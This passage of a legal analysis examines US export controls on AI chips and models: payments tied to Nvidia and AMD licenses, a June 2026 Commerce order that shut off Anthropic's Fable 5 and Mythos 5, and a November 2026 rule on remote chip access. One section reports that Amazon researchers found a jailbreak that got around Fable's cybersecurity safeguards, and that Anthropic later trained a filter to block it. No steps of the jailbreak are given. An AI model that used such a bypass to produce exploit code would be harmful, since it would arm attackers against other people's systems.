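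Article II gives the government little support for the payments, because the President has no independent power to tax exports. *Learning Resources* helps the government in one way, since the Supreme Court contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which it said does authorize duties.

A challenger would probably not need the major questions doctrine. The doctrine is mainly used against agencies that claim a huge power based on vague statutory wording, whereas the objections to these payments rest on express bans in ECRA and the Constitution. The constitutional argument, based on the Export Clause, does not depend on what Congress authorized.

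A challenger to the Section 232 tariff could use the major questions doctrine as a fallback, arguing that Congress never clearly let the President tax goods that he had ordered into the country. But the sums are modest compared with those in earlier cases. At $600 million a quarter, the tariff would raise about $2.4 billion a year, while roughly $50 billion was at stake in the eviction case. Congress also clearly authorized some tariffs under Section 232, so the harder question is whether this one adjusts imports, which ordinary statutory interpretation is better suited to answer.

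### Who could sue

Nvidia and AMD have the simplest claim to standing because they make the payments. They could seek refunds in the Court of International Trade, as importers did over the emergency tariffs. Because the suit would challenge a Section 232 tariff, it would probably avoid ECRA's limits on judicial review. But the Congressional Research Service points out that a chipmaker that won a refund might lose its licenses.

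Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, most of whom would complain about the licenses. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei face new competition from the H200. American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who now rent computing power from them, and American AI developers would face better-equipped Chinese rivals. Other buyers might wait longer or pay more for chips because Nvidia shares limited factory capacity in Taiwan with companies such as Apple and Qualcomm.

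These plaintiffs would have to show that the unlawful payment caused their injury. Dong argues that it did because Trump granted the licenses in exchange for the money. This argument works only if the government would withdraw the licenses once it could no longer collect the payment. The administration has also given other reasons for allowing the sales, so a court might conclude that ending the payment would leave the competition unchanged.

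Chinese buyers could claim that the payment raised their prices, though they are unlikely to risk their supply by suing.

States are more plausible challengers. Most of them tax a company's profits according to the share of its sales made in the state, so a payment that lowers Nvidia's profits also lowers their revenue. If Nvidia absorbed $600 million in payments, made 10% of its sales in a state and faced a 9% tax rate there, the state would lose about $5.4 million. The government would answer that the deal increased the state's revenue, because Nvidia would not have made the sales without it. The state would have to persuade a court to compare its revenue with what it would have collected if Nvidia had received the licenses without paying for them.

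In the only known lawsuit over the payments, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, claiming that ECRA forbids the arrangement. They asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to stop the payments. Even if they win, the court may not have to decide whether the payments are lawful.

On November 12, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, asked Lutnick to preserve records about the tariff, the licenses and the Commerce Department's contacts with Nvidia. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they described an apparent "unconstitutional export tax system". They acted after press reports that U.S. intelligence officials had identified a Chinese executive close to Huang as an intelligence asset. They also cited reports that the department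 had approved buyers with military ties, including some with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

As members of the minority party, Wyden and Neal could not force Lutnick to hand anything over. But the records could matter in court if they showed that officials had designed the tariff to collect a license fee. The allegations about buyers are less relevant to the payment's legality. They cast doubt on how carefully BIS screened the sales, and ECRA makes that screening very hard to challenge.

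*Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Democrats later opened a second inquiry, into whether Nvidia had improperly influenced a federal investigation of suspected chip smuggling. Huang had resigned earlier that month.

Nobody appears to have challenged either payment directly in court. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping may slightly increase its incentive to sue, since a company that is not using its licenses has less to lose. Nvidia may also have paid several hundred million dollars that it could try to recover.

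## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the export laws it uses for chips to restrict AI models that stay on their developer's servers, whereas chips have to cross a border to reach a Chinese buyer. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, an American AI company, requiring it to get a license before giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. Lutnick lifted the requirement on June 30.

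ECRA's wording fits this order much less well than it fits the chip controls, because people who use a model receive its answers, not the model itself. No court ruled on the order.

### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 was the public version of the underlying model, Mythos 5. The models could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable had safeguards against such uses, but researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a jailbreak, or way around them.

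The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a person familiar with the company said the government gave it 90 minutes to pull the model and had never mentioned a national security threat before.

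Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the government had assessed the risks itself and had not acted on "a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute.

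On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He cited a review of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls.

By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

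### Foreign spies and Canadian programmers

Lutnick relied partly on a section of the EAR about military intelligence. That section lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in a few listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces, so the term does not cover criminal hackers or civilian spy agencies.

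The order covered foreign nationals from every country. It would have covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto using Fable to repair a shop's website, even though Canada is not on the list and the programmer has no military ties. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on this basis "without precedent".

The government's best argument is that the section covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a false name or borrow someone's account in Toronto, and Anthropic had admitted that it could not sort its users by nationality. BIS used similar reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule to justify controls on chips going to friendly countries. That reasoning is somewhat more convincing for AI models, because sharing a password is easier than smuggling chips.

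A challenger would answer that almost anything could be diverted. If BIS could require a license for every foreign customer because one of them might be a spy, the list of countries would limit nothing. The challenger could add that Lutnick could have issued a narrower order requiring Anthropic to verify its customers or to block accounts with links to the listed countries.

An order's military connection has to come from evidence about the item, the user or the use, not just from citing a military provision. The evidence about the item was fairly good, though Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak added. A model that can break into computer networks is useful to an intelligence service, and Mayer Brown thinks the reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern.

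There was much less public evidence about users. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and its spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks, according to Fortune. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of foreign spies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the facts behind his military-intelligence finding. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. If so, the Defense Department did not have to agree with the finding, which makes it less persuasive.

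A court might never examine these facts, since judges accepted a bare presidential finding in the 1936 arms embargo case and did not look at the evidence of forced labor in the Esquel case. The facts would matter more under Justice Gorsuch's approach to the major questions doctrine, because the judge would have to decide whether the President had any power of his own over the subject. The President has a plausible claim to such power over access by Russian military intelligence, but very little over access by a Canadian repairing a website.

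The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In the resulting suit, a divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The ruling offers only limited support for the export order because choosing the military's suppliers is much closer to the commander in chief's role than deciding which private customers may use a product.

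### Interim controls on an emerging technology

Lutnick also cited ECRA's provision on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls. This provision fits the order's worldwide reach better because it requires no link to military intelligence or particular countries.

The order's weakness is procedural. The four House members asked whether the department had identified the models as an emerging technology through the required interagency process and public comment. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

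The government could argue that interim controls exist for urgent cases, and that a public comment period would be useless when the company had just released the model. The challenger could reply that an interim control lets BIS act before it has written a full rule, but not before the government has identified the technology. The challenger has the better reading. A judge might find this limit clear enough for ultra vires review, although the government would say that Congress left the timing to the executive.

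The provision also covers only "technology", meaning the information needed to make or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable or Mythos was needed for. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so its drafters were not thinking of products like Claude.

### Is an answer an export?

Even if an AI model is controlled technology, BIS can require a license only when someone exports, reexports or transfers it. ECRA defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS treats such a release, known as a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a California chip company that shows a controlled blueprint to a Canadian employee on a work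 visa has exported the blueprint to Canada.

Under the EAR, a company can release technology to a foreign person by letting them inspect something that reveals it, or by exchanging it with them in speech or writing. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export controls because they are "the actual technology item itself".

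The programmer in Toronto receives much less. She types a prompt, Anthropic's computers run the model, and she gets text back without ever seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review points out that BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet was generally not an export.

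The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model can acquire many of the original's abilities even though its developer never obtains the original's weights. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The government could therefore argue that the answers gradually reveal the technology, and that treating access as harmless ignores how people copy AI models.

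The EAR's treatment of ordinary software weakens this argument. Giving a foreign person in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code, the converted form that computers run, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct an approximation of the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release.

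The comparison is even more favorable to Anthropic because someone with object code has a complete working copy of the program and can study it for years, whereas Anthropic can cut off a Fable user at any time. But it mainly helps with foreign users inside the United States. Sending controlled object code to Toronto is an ordinary export, so for users abroad Anthropic would rely on the simpler argument that the model never leaves its servers.

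Distillation also requires a great many questions. The risk of it would therefore be a much better reason to limit heavy use, or to require a license for customers who appear to be copying the model, than to cut off a programmer who asks ten questions a day.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the model's answers are the export. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user in Moscow, the code might be technology under the EAR, because it could be information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. The government would then not have to show that the user received the model. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick put the license requirement on the models rather than on any class of answers. Under this theory, the government would have to defend a total ban by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

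The same model can therefore be easy or hard to bring under the export laws, depending on what the foreign person gets:

| What happens | Is it an export of controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sends a copy of the weights to a foreign company | Yes, if the weights are controlled |
| A Canadian engineer in California works with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export to Canada |
| A user in Moscow receives working attack code | Possibly, if the code is controlled technology |
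| A user in Toronto receives a repaired web page | Very unlikely |

Commerce might have done better to use ECRA's separate power to control what Americans do for foreign military, security or intelligence services, which applies even without an export. That power would support an order not to serve a Chinese military-intelligence unit, including one using a false name, but not an order covering every foreigner.

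### Bills that would have filled the gaps

Congress had considered both of the main questions, whether BIS can control an AI model and whether using one remotely is an export.

The ENFORCE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in May 2024, would have amended ECRA to give BIS express authority over AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, such as those that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or automate cyberattacks. It would also have let BIS require Americans to get a license before working with foreigners on such systems. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote use of items already subject to the EAR.

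A challenger would say that Lutnick used a letter to claim the powers these bills were meant to grant. The government could answer that legislators often propose bills to remove doubts about a power an agency already has. That answer is fair for model weights, which resemble the technical data that BIS has controlled for decades. It is weaker for remote access, because BIS had said for years that such access was generally not an export.

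These bills and the order's novelty would both help a major questions challenge. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The government would probably argue that two products from one company, off the market for 18 days, do not amount to a major question. But in the eviction case the Supreme Court also considered what else the agency could do under its reading of the statute. If answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, BIS could require a license for nearly every foreign customer of every American AI company, and perhaps for foreign users of other online software.

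Kessler's testimony would help the challenger show how broad the claimed power is. President Trump's June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary program for developers to share new models with the government before release, and had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler was asked what would happen if a company did not take part, and he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A challenger could argue that BIS was using export law to make a domestic program compulsory without a vote in Congress. The government would reply that keeping hacking tools from foreigners is an ordinary purpose of export controls, and that Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no way to identify them.

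If a court reached the major questions doctrine, the challenger would probably win on ordinary users' access to the models. The government would have a much better chance of defending a control on the weights.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its product around Fable. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

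MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow and violated the APA. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and argued that the model was protected as informational material. The MLex and Next Web reports and the Harvard Law Review essay do not list the major questions doctrine among Legion's arguments.

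Legion probably had standing because it had paid for access and lost it, and Anthropic would very likely have restored the service if a judge had blocked the order, as it did when Lutnick lifted the controls. As a customer, Legion was also freer to sue than Anthropic, which was negotiating with the Commerce Department and would need its goodwill for later releases. Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership".

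The APA claim would have faced ECRA's exemption from ordinary review, so Legion would have needed to show that the order violated a clear statutory prohibition, as Changji had to in the Esquel case. The best candidates were ECRA's process for identifying emerging technologies and the protection for informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion could have tried to continue, because courts sometimes decide a case even after the government stops the disputed conduct if it remains free to resume. Lutnick had expressly kept the option to resume, but with its model back, Legion could no longer show that it urgently needed an injunction.

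## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The order on Anthropic's models was hard to fit into export law because foreign users received the models' answers, not the models themselves. Chips had raised a similar problem for years. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in a data center in another country, and BIS had said that renting out computing power was not an export. On November 19, 2026, BIS published an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The rule requires suppliers to get a license to send chips to a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

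Those chips cross a border on their way to the data center, so ECRA's wording supports this requirement well. It gives less support to the rule's requirements for data centers that already have their chips. No court has ruled on either part of the rule.

### A thousand chips near Oslo

The license requirement applies when an exporter knows that advanced chips will serve a data center that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. For example, a company based in Ireland counts as one of these companies if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

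Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

It takes fewer of the more powerful chips. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives AMD's MI325X as its other example of a chip BIS may now license for China. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

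| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

Suppose a Norwegian company orders 2,000 H200s for a data center near Oslo. If it plans to rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai, those chips total 15.8 million TPP, and a supplier who knows of the plan needs a license. If it plans to rent out only 700, the total is about 11.1 million, and the rule does not apply. Splitting the 1,000 chips evenly between two buildings and running them as one system would not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up "linked data centers", according to Morrison Foerster. An American chip also still counts when it is built into a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

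Suppose the company first rents all its chips to a German carmaker. Two years later the carmaker leaves, and the Shanghai developer rents 1,000 of them. The Norwegian company now needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS warned that they would otherwise "face future export restrictions".

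BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, could therefore rent any number of chips near Oslo to pick videos for its users, but the company renting them out would need a license if ByteDance used them to train a general-purpose language model.

### Why BIS controls the chip and not the rental

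In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud customer receives the results of a calculation while the provider keeps the chip.

BIS can defend the new rule without giving up that position. The license requirement attaches to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chip, and BIS treats the data center's service to Chinese companies as the chip's end use. ECRA plainly covers exports of commodities, and end-use controls have long made licenses depend on what a buyer plans to do with an item. BIS therefore does not have to argue that the Shanghai developer receives an export each time it logs in. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position a good deal but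 does not entirely overturn it.

BIS had been more cautious before. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS told cloud providers to ask whether certain customers meant to export the models they trained, and to apply for a license if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The license was still for exporting a model. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider might require a license if the exporter knew the provider would train models for a Chinese weapons program or military-intelligence body. Under the November rule, the exporter needs a license even if the Chinese customer has no known link to such a program or body.

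The rule does not stop the owner of a chip in a Virginia data center from renting it to the Shanghai developer, because the chip never leaves the country. American officials can monitor data centers in Virginia more easily than in Oslo, which partly justifies the difference. But BIS would also have had trouble covering the Virginia chip under ECRA, because there would be no export to license. In June 2026 two House members introduced a bill aimed at American cloud providers. It would only let them report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

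### Chips that have already arrived

The Norwegian company's change of tenant is harder to bring under the statute than its original order. ECRA and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS can argue that replacing a carmaker with an AI developer changes the chips' end use, and possibly their end user.

That reading works fairly well when one tenant rents a thousand chips for a year, but badly when a cloud company pools its chips and reassigns them to different customers every few minutes. The company would then be transferring chips all day, even though the chips stay where they are. A challenger would argue that the end use is running a cloud service, which stays the same whoever the customers are.

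The 90-day deadline has the weakest basis in ECRA. A data center that has served the same Shanghai customer since 2025 does nothing new on February 17, 2027. No chip moves, and neither the use nor the user changes, so it is hard to identify an export or transfer that the license would permit. BIS may have seen this difficulty, because it threatened future restrictions rather than saying that continued service would itself be an offense. It has ample power to carry out that threat. After the Esquel ruling, if BIS put a data center on the Entity List for ignoring the deadline, a court would be unlikely to remove it.

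In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. BIS writes that exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries. If "for" covers chips sent to a data center with a Chinese tenant, some suppliers may have broken the law before the rule existed. Wiley Rein, by contrast, write that export controls "did not bar" data centers from providing such access. News coverage also treated it as legal. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as closing a loophole.

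A company that BIS penalized for an earlier deployment could argue that it lacked fair notice, without relying on the major questions doctrine. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out findings against two broadcasters because the government had not given them fair notice that brief indecency could break the rules. The ruling rested on due process, and companies can still bring constitutional claims despite ECRA's exemption from ordinary review. The government would answer that its cloud opinions concerned the service a provider sells, and that it never told exporters they could ship chips to a company acting as a front for a Chinese buyer. That answer could be enough if the data center was a sham, but not if it was real and openly rented to Chinese customers.

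### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would have given BIS express authority over remote access, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* adds "remote access" to ECRA's main grant of power, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines the term as a foreign person's access to a controlled item "through a network connection" from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

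The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. In December, the House included three chip bills in its text of the annual defense bill, but not this one. The House had also passed a version in September 2024, which lapsed in the Senate.

A challenger could quote the bill's supporters. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under the laws and regulations as written, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said the laws did not "explicitly cover" remote access and that the bill would give BIS the authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill "broadens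 the scope" of the export control system. Ten months after the vote, BIS acted without the new law. The Supreme Court counted similar histories against the government in the power plant and student loan cases.

BIS has avoided a duty that the bill would also have imposed on the Commerce Secretary, who would have had to keep two congressional committees informed about any planned regulation of remote access, including the risk it addressed and its possible effect on the American economy.

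But the bill would authorize much more than BIS has done. It would let the agency control a foreigner's remote use of a chip located in Virginia, and bar people who broke the rules from using controlled items remotely. Even if Lawler is right that ECRA does not cover remote access, BIS could still be right that it covers delivering a chip to a data center that will provide such access. Amo also praised President Biden for acting against remote access in the Diffusion Rule and complained that President Trump had dropped it without a replacement, so he evidently thought BIS had some power to act under existing law.

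The Senate's inaction is weaker evidence than the repeated votes in the power plant case. The House approved stricter controls by a huge margin and the Senate did nothing, which could mean that senators opposed the idea, were busy, or thought that BIS could already act. This history most weakens the government's case for the change-of-tenant provision and the 90-day deadline, where the rule comes closest to regulating access itself.

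### Would a court see a major question?

The rule is broad enough that a Norwegian company renting Taiwanese-made chips to a Chinese developer may need permission from the U.S. government, even if the only American company involved is the one that designed the chips. BIS left its cloud opinions in place for nearly 18 years before narrowing them, so a challenger could argue that BIS is claiming a new power that it had long said it did not have.

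The economic stakes are less certain. Matching the roughly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case would take about 1.7 million H200s at $30,000 each, and it is not clear that Chinese companies rent nearly that many abroad. A court might instead treat the rule as one part of the chip controls, whose combined stakes are probably large enough to count as major. BIS has made that approach easier to justify by calling the rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

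Even if the question is major, the government still has clear statutory wording for new shipments. ECRA authorizes licenses for exports of commodities, and BIS has to decide which shipments to allow. It would be odd if the agency could ban a chip from going to Norway but could not ask what the buyer would do with it. ECRA's separate power to list dangerous end uses fits less well, since it is tied to weapons and threatening military programs, and most of a data center's work may involve neither. The government does not need that power for new shipments if its general power over items is enough.

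The military evidence is broad but not specific to any customer. BIS says that advanced models could help a hostile country develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, spy on or disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation. This matches ECRA's language about military potential. But the rule distinguishes customers only by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so BIS has to rely, as it did in 2022, on the belief that a private Chinese company may end up helping the Chinese army.

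A challenger could add that renting out a chip is safer than selling it, because the owner can see who is using it and cut them off. In a January 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), BIS agreed to consider allowing sales of H200s to China if the buyers screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. If that screening is adequate in China, it is hard to see why it would not be adequate in Norway. The government could point out that it treats sales and rentals alike, since both need a license and get case-by-case review. It could also say that cutting off a customer comes too late once the customer has trained a model and downloaded the weights, which it can keep and copy without the chips.

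The size of the threshold also matters, because BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models. A judge would probably accept that a limit in this range has something to do with advanced AI. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, Nvidia chips with about the same TPP as an H200. At the same efficiency, 760 H200s could do that work in about five months, and a company could rent from several unconnected data centers at once. The threshold does look too low when measured against the Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled a model's weights once its training reached 10^26 operations. Even at their theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, 760 H200s would take more than four years to perform that many.

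The exemption for recommender systems helps the government somewhat. ECRA calls for controls "tailored" to serious threats, and BIS left out a large commercial use that it considers harmless. The exemption also makes the rule look less like a bid to control cloud computing in general. But a tenant can switch the same chip from ranking videos to training a language model by changing the software. BIS has defended its other controls by arguing that nobody can reliably separate civilian from military uses, and a challenger would ask why it trusts data centers to do so for online shops but not for translation services or drug research. BIS may have a good technical answer, since recommender systems put a fairly distinctive load on a data center.

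A major questions challenge to the license requirement for new shipments would therefore probably fail. The provisions on chips already abroad are more vulnerable, but a company suing in Washington would still have to identify a clear prohibition. The D.C. Circuit held in the Esquel case that a bill Congress has not passed does not count as one. A data center operator criminally charged over a change of tenant would have a stronger case, because he could argue that no transfer had taken place.

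### Five countries with a license requirement of their own

BIS also required a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centers' customers are. It said these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

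Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, subject to monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor could not. The control on remote access would still apply to both, so if Microsoft planned to rent 1,000 of the H200s to the Shanghai developer, its supplier would need a license despite the exemption.

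This is the most conventional part of the rule. BIS has always decided which countries' buyers need a license, and it did not bring back the Diffusion Rule's national quotas. Its reason for choosing these five countries is less clear. Megaspeed, a data center company that officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, is based in Singapore. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a small news site, criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence. A court probably would not require such evidence, given the 1936 arms embargo case.

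Foreign companies might object that the exemption protects American cloud companies from competition. BIS could reply that it can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, and that ECRA directs it not to damage American technological leadership.

BIS also threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports from them. ECRA covers exports, so the government would need another statute to restrict imports. After the tariff ruling, it could not use IEEPA to impose tariffs on those countries' goods.

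### A BIS rule written by the Treasury

According to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, and the two directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, under an executive order.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

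It is unclear how literally to take the statement. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule. BIS issued it under its own name and listed its own officials as contacts.

Drafting outside the Commerce Department probably does not make the rule unlawful. ECRA gives its main power to the President, who can direct the Commerce Department and use his own staff to work out the details. A challenger could respond that the act gives many specific powers to the Commerce Secretary and does not name the Treasury among the departments the Secretary must consult. If the Secretary had merely signed another department's decision, the wrong official would have made it. But courts usually presume that an official who issues a rule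 has made the decision in it, and nothing in ECRA clearly forbids another department from writing the draft.

BIS's statement that it did not write the rule could do more damage in an argument about expertise. Some justices doubt an agency's claim to a large power outside its field, and the statement weakens the usual defense of the chip rules, which is that BIS knows chips and their military uses. The Treasury's expertise is in sanctions and finance, and it led trade talks with China in 2025, so a challenger might also suspect that bargaining had shaped the rule. The National Security Council's part helps the government by supporting the claim that the President's security advisers saw a real threat. But direct White House involvement would not by itself satisfy the major questions doctrine. President Trump imposed the emergency tariffs himself, and three justices still applied the doctrine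 to them.

Nobody appears to have sued over the rule by early December 2026. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. The deadline for existing data centers is four weeks later. If the rule hasn't changed by then, an operator without a license would have a strong reason to sue, but it would be suing the agency that decides whether it can buy its next chips.
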